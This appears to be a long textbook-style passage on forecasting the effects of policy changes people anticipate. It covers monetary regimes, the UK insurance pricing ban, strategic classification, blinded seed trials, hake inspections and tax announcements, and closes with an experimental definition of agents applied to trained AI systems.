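The critique shows that a forecast can be wrong, but not by how much. Many Keynesian economists replied that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. In the small model, the size of the error depends on how quickly people revise their expectations.

Suppose people know that the central bank always aims at the same rate of money growth, either 3% or 5%, and that actual growth varies around the aim with a standard deviation of 2 points. At first they are 98% sure that the aim is 3%. A year of 5% growth is only about 1.65 times as likely under a 5% aim as under a 3% aim, so after one such year they are still 97% sure, and the old line's prediction for that year is nearly right. After eight such years they are only 47% sure. They now expect growth of about 4.05%, so another year at 5% raises output by less than half of what the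 line predicts.

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) contains a fuller model of this kind. The central bank switches at random between two *regimes*, or ways of setting money growth. People can't see which regime is in force, but they know the odds of a switch and infer the regime from past money growth. Leeper and Zha split the effect of an intervention into a *direct effect*, which assumes the regime is fixed and known, and an *expectations-formation effect*, which comes from changes in beliefs about the regime. A standard statistical model captures only the direct effect.

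The table compares the effects on output of two ways of adding the same total amount of unexplained money growth. One adds a small amount every month for four years, and the other adds twelve times as much per month but stops after four months. Both effects are measured at the end of the four years, relative to the usual variation in direct effects.

| Regimes' average money growth | Pattern of the change | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
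|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 13% | Small, for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 3% and 13% | Large, for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 6.4% and 9.4% | Small, for 48 months | 3.32 | −0.06 |
| 6.4% and 9.4% | Large, for 4 months | 0.19 | −0.05 |

In the first row, people become almost certain that the high-growth regime has arrived, and this belief cancels the gain in output. The large, brief change also convinces them for a few months, but they return to their old belief when it stops. A small, lasting change is therefore riskier for a forecaster than a large, brief one.

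Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect is well within two standard deviations of zero. Such a change looks like the bank's ordinary behaviour, so people have no reason to revise their beliefs. An immodest change can also be harmless. The one in the third row has a direct effect above 3 but barely alters beliefs. There, money growth has larger random swings and returns to its average sooner under the high-growth regime than under the other regime, so a small rise that lasts for years doesn't look like a switch to the high-growth regime.

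They applied the test to US Federal Reserve decisions. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%. Keeping it there for four years would have had a direct effect on output 7 standard deviations from normal, so their statistical model could not reliably predict the result. Raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months would have been modest, with scores of −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Yet the model's estimated chance of a recession in 1991 was 53% under this tighter course, compared with 27% under the course the Federal Reserve took.

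The test assumes that people are confident about the current regime. If they already suspect a switch, a change that passes the test may convince them. People in the model also learn only from what the bank does. If a bank announces a new regime and people believe it, their expectations can change before money growth does. The size of the change in money growth is then a poor guide to whether people will respond.

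### Building a new rule out of old surprises

Forecasters can also predict the effects of some announced changes from past data, if the data include cases where people received news about the future. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to combine several such cases to predict the effect of a new central-bank rule.

Suppose that under the new rule the interest rate would be 1 point higher both this year and next. Past data contain two kinds of surprise. The first raised the rate by 1 point for one year and lowered that year's output by 0.3%. The second raised the rate by half a point at once and by 1 point the year after, with people learning of both steps at the start, and it lowered output in the first year by 0.7%. Half of the first surprise plus the whole of the second gives exactly the path that the new rule requires:

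this year: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1  
next year: 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1

The predicted fall in this year's output is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.85%.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, would use the first surprise twice, once in each year. The interest rate would follow the same path, but the predicted fall in this year's output would be only 0.3%, because the method assumes people don't expect next year's rise. McKay and Wolf's combination puts all the news at the start, so people can take the whole path into account when they decide. It gives a pre-policy answer without a full model of how people choose.

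This works under two assumptions. The first is that effects are linear, so half a surprise has half the effect and two surprises together have the sum of their separate effects. The second is that people respond to the central bank's rule only through the interest rates they expect from it, so they behave the same way under any two rules that lead to the same expected rates.

Many standard models satisfy the second assumption, but McKay and Wolf point out that it fails when the government knows things that the public has to infer, as in a model that Lucas published in 1972. The same is true of the suppliers described above, because a more erratic central bank changes how much they read into a price rise, and no combination of surprises from a steadier period would reveal that change. The method is also poorly suited to measures that change long-run averages, such as a new inflation target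 or the permanent rise in money growth from 3% to 5%.

The evidence is also limited. Matching any possible path over 20 periods would take 20 different kinds of surprise, but McKay and Wolf have only two for US interest rates, one with short-lived effects on the rate and one with more gradual effects. They combine the two to match the rule they want as closely as they can. They estimate how the economy would respond to a setback to investment under five alternative rules. The match is good for four, including a target for total spending in the economy, and poor for a fixed interest rate.

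### A ban on charging loyal customers more

When no similar change has happened before, a forecaster has to model the agents' choices directly. Hammond and colleagues do this for a British ban on price differences in home insurance. Insurers had been attracting new customers with low prices and then charging them more each time they renewed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, proposed the ban. It expected customers to switch insurers less often and to benefit on average, with lower prices for those who renewed and higher prices for those who switched.

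The model has two insurers and uses UK figures from 2013 to 2018. A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. "Savvy" customers, 72% of the total, can switch insurers, which takes time and trouble valued at £38. The other 28% are "inert" and never switch. The first insurer starts with 60% of all customers and the second with 40%. Neither insurer can tell savvy customers from inert ones.

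Before the ban, each insurer offers the other's customers a price of £206, which just covers its cost. A savvy customer will leave if the renewal price is above 206 + 38 = £244, so both insurers charge £244. Charging inert customers the full £296 would earn £90 from 28% of customers, or an average of £25.20 per customer, which is less than the £38 per customer an insurer earns by keeping everyone. Customers get 296 − 244 = £52 of value beyond what they pay. They would get the same by switching, since 296 − 206 − 38 = £52.

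A forecaster who held the offer to new customers fixed would expect the ban to extend the £206 price to everyone, and customers' gain to rise to £90. But the insurers know of the ban when they set their prices, so Hammond and colleagues treat it as a pre-policy intervention. In their solution the first insurer charges everyone £288 and the second charges everyone £250. The first insurer's customers gain £8, whether they stay or pay £250 plus £38 to switch, and the second insurer's customers gain £46:

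0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20

Hammond and colleagues print £23.12, a small slip. On either figure, customers lose more than half of their gain.

The ban does this by making it expensive to compete for new customers. Before the ban, an insurer could offer its rival's customers £206 without lowering the price for its own, and that offer kept the rival's renewal price down to £244. Under the ban, an insurer that cuts its price to win new customers has to give the same cut to all its existing ones, including those who would never leave. Both insurers therefore compete less, and renewing customers pay £250 or £288 instead of £244. Two of the expected benefits, cheaper renewals and a gain for the average customer, turn into losses.

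Hammond and colleagues then add a second measure that makes switching free. A savvy customer will now leave over a £1 price difference, so a small price cut can win much of the rival's business, and competing becomes worthwhile again. In their solution, everyone pays £224 and gains £72.

The prices after the ban are not an equilibrium. Savvy customers of the first insurer are indifferent between staying at £288 and leaving. If they leave, the first insurer keeps only its inert customers and earns 0.168 × 82 = £13.80 per customer in the market. It could cut its price to £287, keep everyone, and earn 0.6 × 81 = £48.60. If they stay, the second insurer earns 0.4 × 44 = £17.60, but could earn 0.4 × 90 = £36 by charging £296. No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either, so the insurers would have to choose their prices at random.

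The ban still harms customers in that case. An insurer is sure of keeping its own customers if it charges £37 more than the lowest price its rival might set, so it will never choose a price that would earn less than this guaranteed profit even if it won every savvy customer. Applying this argument to each insurer in turn rules out all prices below £249, so renewing customers pay more than the old £244. The insurers earn at least £83.60 of the £90 available per customer, leaving customers with at most £6.40. Free switching still helps customers, who gain about £61 if inert customers never move, while the insurers together earn about £29.

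The model is less informative about switching itself. Hammond and colleagues report that between 0% and 72% of customers switch before the ban and either 0% or 43.2% after it. Averaging the possible outcomes, they find a fall of 14.4 percentage points. This average has little meaning because all the customers who switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. An insurer losing them at £244 could keep them by charging £243.

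### What happened after the ban

The ban, which took effect on 1 January 2022, requires insurers to charge renewing customers no more than they would charge equivalent new customers. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), by four FCA economists, stud ​ies its effects using data on millions of policies from 2019 to early 2024. The 16 home insurers in the study had about 80% of the market.

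| Home insurance | Model, before | Model, after | Actual average, 2019–2021 | Actual average, 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers pay | £206 | £250 | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Renewing customers pay | £244 | £250 or £288 | £272.02 | £271.53 |

New customers now pay much more, as both the regulator and the model predicted. The gap between what new and renewing customers pay fell from £95 to £49. Chan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to legitimate differences between the two groups and to occasional pricing errors.

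The model predicted a jump in renewal prices, but they barely moved. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, and insurers' expected cost of claims rose by 49% over the period, so renewal prices might well have gone up without the ban. The share of home customers who left their insurer fell only from 26% in 2020 to 25% in 2022. Chan and colleagues left out 2021 because some customers may have switched early in response to the coming rules.

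To separate the effect of the ban from that of inflation, the evaluation compared groups of policies on which insurers had raised prices steeply for loyal customers with groups on which they had not, since the ban should affect the first kind more. It found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. For motor insurance, it estimated a saving of £6.63 per policy, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. The regulator had forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years for the two markets together, but the evaluation supports about £1.6 billion, all of it in motor insurance.

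This comparison could miss the effect that Hammond and colleagues' model predicts. If the ban weakens competition across the whole market, prices rise for both kinds of policy, and comparing them does not reveal the increase. An insurer that never charged loyal customers more can still raise its prices when its rivals stop offering bargains. So finding no measurable effect is not strong evidence that customers avoided a loss.

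The FCA's package of rules also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal, and therefore to switch. The 2022 reform was therefore somewhere between the ban that the model predicts would do harm and the combination of measures that it predicts would help, and a result near zero is consistent with that.

A pre-policy calculation can include only the responses that the modeller has thought of, and insurers also have options that the model leaves out. Chan and colleagues describe how a company could launch a new brand at a low price, raise the price for all the brand's customers once it has enough of them, and then repeat this with another brand. It could also sell a basic policy cheaply to newcomers while existing customers stay on a more expensive one. The number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban, according to a price comparison site. Chan and colleagues found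 no general thinning of cover in their own data, though a quarter of the insurers they sampled didn't sell essentials policies. The consumer group Fairer Finance accepted that the ban's effect is hard to isolate, but called it strange that the regulator had distanced itself from the idea that the ban sped up the move to thinner cover.

### Scoring rules that people adapt to

The same problem arises when a school, bank or employer publishes a rule for scoring people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the institution moves first and commits to a rule. The people it scores can see the rule, and they then spend effort or money to change what it measures.

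Suppose a school wants to admit applicants whose ability is at least 60, and past test scores have matched ability exactly. A preparation course adds up to 10 points to the score without improving ability, and applicants consider a place at the school well worth the price of the course. If the school publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone with an ability of 50 or more gets in. If it publishes a pass mark of 70, it admits exactly the applicants it wants, but those with an ability between 60 and 70 have to pay for the course.

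The result is different if the pass mark of 70 is secret and applicants believe it is 60. Only those below 60 take the course, and it never lifts them above 60 because they have no reason to aim higher. The school then admits only people with an ability of 70 or more and turns away many of those it wanted.

In practice, institutions often publish a rule, collect new data and update the rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study where this process leads. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict, and they distinguish two goals:

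- A rule is *stable* if no other rule would do better on the data that this rule produces.
- A rule is *optimal* if it does best when we judge every rule on the data that it would itself produce.

Consider a credit agency that publishes a probability of default, *f*, for a group of borrowers. A worse forecast makes their loans more expensive, so more of them default:

actual probability of default = 0.2 + 0.4*f*

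The agency starts from the 20% default rate it saw before publishing any forecast. After it publishes 20%, 28% of borrowers default. It updates the forecast to 28%, and the rate rises to 31.2%. With further updates, the forecast approaches one third, which is stable because publishing it produces a matching default rate of 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3.

The stable forecast isn't optimal. If we measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the average error is 0.2 + 0.2*f*², which is smallest at *f* = 0. A forecast of zero is too low, since 20% of borrowers still default, but its average error is 0.2, compared with 0.222 for the stable forecast. The error is lower because fewer borrowers default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

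At each update the agency holds borrowers' behaviour fixed, as the economist did with the line for money growth. But here the mistake never shows up as a wrong forecast. When the agency checks its predictions against the data, they are right, so it has no reason to look for a better forecast. To find the optimal one, it would have to know how borrowers respond to forecasts it hasn't tried. It would also have to keep publishing a forecast of zero when its own data show defaults of 20%, which takes the kind of commitment a leader needs.

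Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating settles on a stable rule if people respond weakly enough and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal rules are close. In the credit example, if the 0.4 were 0.05, the stable forecast would be about 0.21 and the optimal forecast about 0.19.

These results describe responses that stay the same from one round to the next. In *When Causal Dynamics Matter*, Willig, Woydt and colleagues (2025) consider interventions that change which variables influence which, so repeating an intervention may not repeat its effect. They propose a type of causal model that represents such changes and demonstrate it on examples from medical treatment and judicial decisions. Researchers commonly use the average effect of past interventions to decide whether to intervene again, but that average can be seriously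 misleading when interventions change the causal relationships.

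## What do experiments find when people do and do not know of a change?

The forecasts in the last section depended on guesses about how people would respond. An experimenter can instead make the same change for some people who know about it and others who don't, and measure the difference. The ideal experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of whether people get the change and whether they believe they have it. Two of those groups would have to believe something false, so researchers usually settle for an approximation.

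### Seed that farmers could not identify

Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, came close to the ideal with cowpea seed in Tanzania. In 2011 they gave 583 randomly chosen households a bag of either traditional seed or a modern variety that had done well in earlier trials. About half the households learned which type they had. The rest took part in a *double-blind* trial, in which neither the farmers nor the staff who handed out the bags knew which type was inside. The two types looked alike and had the same purple fungicide coating. Staff told the blinded farmers that the bag could hold either type and that the modern one was more productive.

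The average harvests were as follows:

| Seed | Farmer knew the type | Farmer did not know the type |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | 9.9 kg | 9.9 kg |
| Traditional | 7.2 kg | 9.4 kg |

Among farmers who knew which seed they had, modern seed produced 36% more than traditional seed. (Bulte and colleagues write 27%, which is how much less the traditional seed produced than the modern seed.) Among farmers who didn't know, the gap was only 5%, which could easily be chance. Traditional seed did about as well as modern seed except when the farmer knew it was traditional.

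Part of the explanation is where farmers planted the seed. Those who knew they had traditional seed used plots of 284 square metres on average, compared with 349 for blinded farmers, so their plants had to compete for space. Farmers who knew they had modern seed used plots of 342 square metres on average, and about 67% of them chose good soil, compared with 47% of those who knew they had traditional seed and 48% of blinded farmers.

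However, these differences explain little of the gap in harvests. Among farmers whose plots the researchers measured, blinded growers of traditional seed harvested more than informed ones, by 0.53 on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for plot size, soil, labour, weeding, chemicals and some household characteristics reduces the gap only to 0.50. The surveys did not capture whatever else the blinded farmers did differently.

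The main weakness of the trial is missing data. Of the 583 households, 163 never planted the seed, 45 planted it but harvested nothing, and 52 were away when staff came to weigh the crop. The losses were similar in all four groups, but the farmers who remained may not be typical. If we count a harvest of zero for those who didn't plant or harvest, the gap between blinded and informed growers of traditional seed falls to 17% and is no longer statistically significant.

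### What blinding holds fixed

Blinding separates the direct effect of a change from the effect of people's response to it, because people who don't know which group they are in can't adjust their behavior to it. But they can still respond to their chance of being in each group, like the patients mentioned earlier who act on the odds that they received the drug.

Bulte and colleagues use a simple model to show what each comparison measures. Let *m* be 1 for modern seed and 0 for traditional seed. Let *b* be the farmer's extra effort, from 0 for someone sure of having traditional seed to 1 for someone sure of having modern seed. Then, apart from random variation,

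harvest = *A* + *S* × *m* + *E* × *b* + *J* × *m* × *b*

Here *A* is the ordinary harvest, *S* is the direct effect of modern seed, *E* is the effect of extra effort with either seed, and *J* is the additional benefit of using both together. The model gives three different effects of modern seed:

| Comparison | Effect on the harvest |
|---|---|
| Farmers know which seed they have | *S* + *E* + *J* |
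| Farmers are blinded | *S* + *b* × *J* |
| Someone secretly swaps in modern seed for a farmer who expects traditional seed | *S* |

The secret swap is the post-policy intervention as we have defined it, and no group in the trial received it. The blinded comparison also holds behaviour fixed, but at the level farmers chose when they thought they might have modern seed. The two give the same result only if *b* or *J* is zero.

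The harvests suggest that *b* was far from zero. Blinded farmers got 2.2 kg more from traditional seed than informed farmers did, so *E* × *b* is 2.2. If blinded farmers made half of the extra effort, *E* would be about 4.3, and matching the other harvests would require *J* to be about −4.4. Extra effort would then do nothing for modern seed, which is hard to believe. If they made all of the extra effort, *E* is 2.2, and both the open and the blinded comparison give an *S* + *J* of about 0.5 kg. Bulte and colleagues also suggest that being in the blinded trial may have affected farmers in much the same way as being given modern seed. Harvests varied too much from farm to farm for the averages to determine *b*.

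A government that hands out modern seed will tell farmers what it is, so it needs a pre-policy answer. The open comparison comes closer to giving one, but the farmers in it were responding to the seed's reputation, because they didn't know how well it would grow on their land. Of those given modern seed, 58% said the harvest was no better than the year before. If the seed has little advantage, farmers who have grown it for a few seasons may stop giving it special treatment, and much of the 36% would disappear.

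The gain from a larger cowpea harvest is also smaller than it looks if farmers would otherwise have given the land and care to another crop. Bulte and colleagues suggest measuring a household's total income, which would include such losses, but income varies so much for other reasons that the effect would be harder to detect.

The blinded comparison is more useful to a plant breeder who wants to know whether the seed itself is better. Bulte and colleagues also quote an example from medicine, by Anup Malani, in which an ulcer patient who expects a drug to work may also eat less spicy food. A drug company that didn't blind its patients might credit the drug with the benefits of the diet.

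### Inspections that vendors learned to evade

In the seed trial, farmers planted once and had little chance to revise their plans. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) followed people who could adapt from day to day. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. Many market vendors ignored the ban, so in 2015 the national fisheries service began regular inspections, fining vendors caught selling hake $200 (about two weeks' earnings) and confiscating the fish.

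The vendors work in groups that move together between several street markets during the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of the 106 groups to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and 44 on days that varied from week to week. They visited some groups once a week and others twice. To measure illegal sales, researchers sent "mystery shoppers" to stalls about 900 times to pose as customers and try to buy hake.

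The table shows how much inspections reduced the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake, compared with groups that had neither inspections nor a separate information campaign for consumers.

| Type of inspection | Reduction (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Once a week | 16.2 | 9.0 |

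The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also emphasize the difference between one and two visits a week, but that could well be due to chance (p = 0.28).

Vendors evaded the predictable inspections partly by changing where and when they sold hake. The same vendor was more likely to sell it in markets and on weekdays without inspections. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service, not a lottery, chose which of a group's markets to inspect.

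Vendors also found ways to sell hake during inspections. Some kept it in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Inspections reduced the open sale of fresh hake by 17.8 points, but sales in all forms by only 13 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Counting only the fish on display would have overstated the effect of inspections.

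Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model shows why practice at evasion matters so much. In their simulations, selling hake is worth 1 on average, the fine is 18, hiding the fish costs 0.1, and a fully experienced vendor avoids 70% of fines. An average vendor who sells openly breaks even when the chance of an inspection is 1/18, or 5.6%. An experienced vendor who hides the fish breaks even at

(1 − 0.1) / (18 × 0.3) = 16.7%

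So a 10% chance of inspection would deter this vendor at the start of the month, but not after enough visits for the vendor to learn the inspectors' habits.

Each visit therefore raises the vendor's estimate of the risk but also teaches the vendor how to avoid a fine. In the simulations, frequent inspections work better at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn to hide fish, and better again in the long run. Inspecting less often because of the one-month result might be a mistake in the long run. The ban returns every September, and vendors who learned to hide hake in 2015 could presumably do so from the start of the next season.

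Vendors didn't know about the new inspections at first but learned of them from the visits, so over a few weeks the effect of the inspections changed from post-policy to pre-policy. The unpredictable schedule resembles the museum's random patrols, since vendors could learn how often inspectors came but not when they would come next. News of the inspections also reached nearby markets. In uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or "froze" hake, compared with none in markets further away.

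The main comparison of inspection schedules followed a plan that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had registered before collecting all the data, but their tests of how vendors learned did not. The practical lesson about schedules still seems sound. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary from a network that promotes randomised trials, the fisheries service later made its inspections less predictable. The government also expanded the information campaign, which had reduced sales by about 13 points without leading vendors to hide fish.

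### Trials that end before people settle

Companies that run online markets face the same difficulty when they test a change for a few weeks. Suppose 100 advertisers each pay a website's minimum price of $1.00 for an advertising slot, and the website raises the minimum to $1.20. In the first week, ten advertisers lose their slots because their standing bids are too low, and revenue rises from $100 to 90 × $1.20 = $108. Over the next few months, another 20 advertisers move to a rival site, and revenue falls to 70 × $1.20 = $84. The first-week result is close to the post-policy effect, because advertisers chose most of their bids under the old price. The website needs the later figure because the new price would be permanent.

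*Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* points out that such a test leaves two gaps, one between the short run and the long run, and another between a test in which only some people get the change and a decision that applies to everyone. A longer test may not close the second gap. For example, an advertiser may not review its bids if the new price applies to one auction in fifty, however long the test lasts, but may review them at once if the price applies to every auction.

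The paper proposes a way to estimate long-run effects from short-run data and tests it on a laboratory experiment from 1992. Forty players were split equally between two versions of a game with five possible moves. The stakes were $10 and $6 in one version and $15 and $1 in the other. Each player played 240 rounds in four periods of 60. The paper adds a hypothetical organiser who charges a different fee for each move. The aim is to estimate how switching to the $15 and $1 stakes would change the organiser's revenue in the final period, using data only from the first three.

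For one set of fees, the correct answer was an increase of 5.4 cents. Comparing the two versions in the third period gives a fall of 5.1 cents. A common alternative, *difference-in-differences*, compares the groups' changes over time instead of their levels. Applied to the second and third periods, it gives a fall of 16.4 cents. Both methods would have led the organiser to reject a profitable change.

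The proposed method assumes that players reason at one of three levels. First-level players choose at random, second-level players tend to choose moves that do well against random play, and third-level players tend to choose moves that do well against second-level players. The method estimates how many players are at each level, how these numbers change between periods, and what they will be in later periods. Over 25 randomly drawn sets of fees, its average squared error was 0.045, compared with 0.185 for the simple comparison and 0.361 for difference-in-differences.

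This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The "long run" began right after the data ended and lasted only 60 rounds, and the organiser and fees were invented additions to an experiment with a different purpose. The method also relies on a model of how people reason, and a poor model could make the forecasts worse than those from a simple comparison.

The game fits neither of our definitions exactly. Players faced the stakes of their version from the start, so nobody hid the change from them, and they had no earlier policies to carry over. But they still had to learn how their opponents played. People who are told about a change can choose a better policy, but in a game they may need many rounds to find one.

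### Tax cuts announced in advance

Governments often announce a tax cut months or years before it takes effect. During that time people know about the cut but still pay the old rate, so any change in their behaviour comes from revised plans rather than the lower rate itself. In a blinded trial, by contrast, people get the change but can't tailor their behaviour to it.

Mertens and Ravn (2012), in *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated US Tax Policy Shocks*, compared surprise tax changes with ones people knew about beforehand. They used historical records of US tax changes and a statistical model of how the economy moved before and after each one. After the government announced a tax cut but before it took effect, output, investment and hours worked fell, while real wages rose. Once a cut took effect, all of these rose, as did consumption, whether or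 not people had known about the cut in advance.

News of a future tax cut may shrink the economy because people postpone work until the cut takes effect. If the tax on earnings will fall from 40% to 30% next year, work that earns $100 before tax leaves a worker with $60 now and $70 then, so anyone who can postpone some work has a reason to do so. The rise in wages fits this explanation, because employers have to pay more when fewer people want to work, whereas a fall in demand for workers would tend to push wages down.

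Consumption did not change significantly before the tax cuts took effect. We might expect people to start spending some of a future rise in income at once, so perhaps many could not borrow or were not paying attention. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The announcements were not assigned at random either. Congress may announce some kinds of tax cut in advance more often than others, so the two groups of cuts could differ in more than the amount of notice.

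People know about a surprise tax cut from the day it happens, so it is post-policy only for decisions they have already made and can't easily reverse. An owner who built a factory last year planned it under the old rate but now pays the lower one. If the same owner plans another factory next year, the cut is pre-policy for that decision. Comparing surprise tax cuts with announced ones therefore measures the effect of advance notice, which is narrower than the effect of knowing about a cut at all.

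### When the "before" figures have already changed

Advance notice can make the common method of comparing figures from before and after a change unreliable. The method relies on the *no-anticipation* assumption that people behaved in the "before" period as they would have if no change had been coming. If they had already started to adjust, the "before" figures are the wrong baseline.

Suppose one region announces a tax cut and a neighbouring region leaves its taxes alone. Their output is as follows:

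| | Before the announcement | Between announcement and tax cut | After the tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region that cuts its tax | 100 | 98 | 103 |
| Neighbouring region | 100 | 100 | 101 |

An economist who treats the middle column as "before" gets

(103 − 98) − (101 − 100) = 4

Starting from the first column instead gives

(103 − 100) − (101 − 100) = 2

The neighbouring region shows what would have happened without the tax cut, an increase of 1, so the true effect on output after the cut is 2. The first estimate is twice as large because it counts the recovery from the earlier dip as a benefit of the tax cut. In general,

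estimate = true effect − effect of the announcement on the "before" period

which here is 2 − (−2) = 4. Even the true figure of 2 may be temporary, if some of the extra output is work that people had postponed.

A before-and-after comparison instead understates a change's effect when people start complying early. Suppose a government announces a limit on pollution, and factories cut their emissions from 100 to 80 before the limit takes effect and to 70 afterwards. If nothing else affected emissions, the limit reduced them by 30, but a comparison that starts just before it takes effect shows a reduction of only 10. A critic could wrongly argue from this that the limit did little.

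The remedy for this error is to start the comparison before people heard about the change, as the evaluation of the British insurance ban tried to do by leaving out the year before the ban. More observations from the same two periods don't reduce the error. An earlier starting point does leave more time for something else to change in only one of the two places. It can also be hard to say when people first heard, because rumours often come before an official announcement.

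### Finding out before the treatment arrives

Randomised trials can suffer from the same problem, because people may react as soon as they learn which group they are in. Hnilo (2026), in *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, measured this reaction separately in Indian villages by telling farmers their group a month before any of them received the treatment, a soil test with advice on how much fertiliser to use.

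A public lottery decided who would get the test in some villages, and a computer chose privately in others. In both kinds of village, staff read out the names of the farmers in each group at a meeting, so everyone knew who would get a test and only the method of selection differed. Hnilo surveyed the farmers before the selection, between the selection and the delivery of the results, and two weeks after delivery.

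The soil test appeared to have negative effects on the outcomes measured in the lottery villages and no effect in the computer villages. Farmers who got the test behaved alike in both kinds of village, so the difference came from farmers who didn't get it. Those who had lost the public lottery changed their farming practices, their use of inputs such as fertiliser and their money management before anyone had received a test result.

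Hnilo can't say why they reacted. Losing in public may have affected how farmers saw their own abilities or the fairness of the programme. The study also compares many outcomes across several groups, so some differences of this kind will appear by chance. In the month before the results arrived, there was no detectable difference between the two methods in the overall gap between farmers due a test and those who were not.

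The experiment varied how well farmers understood the selection, not whether they knew about the soil test, so it doesn't directly compare a pre-policy intervention with a post-policy one. But its delay lets researchers study people who know about a change and don't yet have it, without deceiving anyone. Hnilo also included villages where no farmer had heard of the programme, and the lottery's losers behaved differently from farmers there. A researcher comparing only winners and losers would have attributed a difference caused by the lottery to the soil test.

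## When can a trained AI system respond to a change?

People can respond to a change once they have heard about it or lived with it for a while. What counts as a response from a trained AI system is less clear, because its behaviour depends on *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Kenton and colleagues provide a starting point by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would choose a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock just big enough to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Watching the rock stop the water wouldn't rule out that it was an agent, so finding agents takes experiments.

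### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure. The experimenter starts with a list of variables and doesn't need to know which are decisions. For each pair of mechanisms, the experimenter changes the first while holding all the others fixed, and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under any setting of the rest, the experimenter adds an arrow from the first to the second in the graph.

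Suppose this produces an arrow from the mechanism for W to the mechanism for V. Two more tests show whether V is a decision and W is a payoff:

- Stop everything that W influences from responding to W. If V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism, W matters for its own sake.
- Stop everything that V influences from responding to V. If V's mechanism no longer responds, V was adapting because of its effects.

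If the arrow passes both tests, V is a decision and W is a payoff of the same agent.

The experiments below use the mouse from the first section, which heads left or right on an icy floor, slips the opposite way 25% of the time, and usually finds the cheese on the right. The variables are its choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. In each experiment, the mouse has time to learn about the change.

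| Experiment | Does the mouse's decision rule change? | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese to the left | Yes | The rule responds to where the cheese is |
| Make the mouse slip 75% of the time | Yes | The rule responds to the ice |
| Hand out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse is, then change the ice | No | Position matters only as a way to get cheese |
| Let a coin toss decide where the mouse ends up, then move the cheese | No | The choice adapts only because of its effects |

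The choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a payoff, and the position is neither.

A single experiment can easily miss an arrow. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both directions are equally good however slippery the ice is, so changing the ice doesn't change the mouse's behavior. Lowering the chance of cheese on the right from 90% to 60% doesn't change it either, because heading right is still better. The experimenter therefore has to try many combinations of settings.

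Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct game under five assumptions:

- Agents play best responses in every situation, which requires that they can learn of each change.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the two tests detect.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.
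- Each agent's decisions can influence its own payoffs, and no two agents share a payoff.

The fourth assumption is very hard to satisfy outside a simulation. A programmer can make simulated customers respond to prices in every conceivable way, but nobody can do this with real customers. The experimenter also has to measure decision rules, which requires observing many rounds after learning has finished.

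The procedure makes mistakes when the last assumption fails. If a person and a robot share a payoff, it labels them as one agent. It can also overlook an agent whose actions don't affect its own payoff but whose decision rule does, through another agent's response to that rule. (AI systems that face copies or predictors of themselves raise a similar problem, which the next section discusses.)

The first assumption causes more trouble for AI. If a system doesn't respond to a change, either it isn't an agent or it had no way to find out about the change. A trained system might find out by receiving a message or by being trained again, and whether it appears to be an agent can depend on which of these the experiment allows.

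### Training as the choice of a policy

The thermostat in the first section couldn't adapt to a heater that cools the room, but its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

They apply the same reasoning to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Most such programs would follow a different policy only after retraining, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not.

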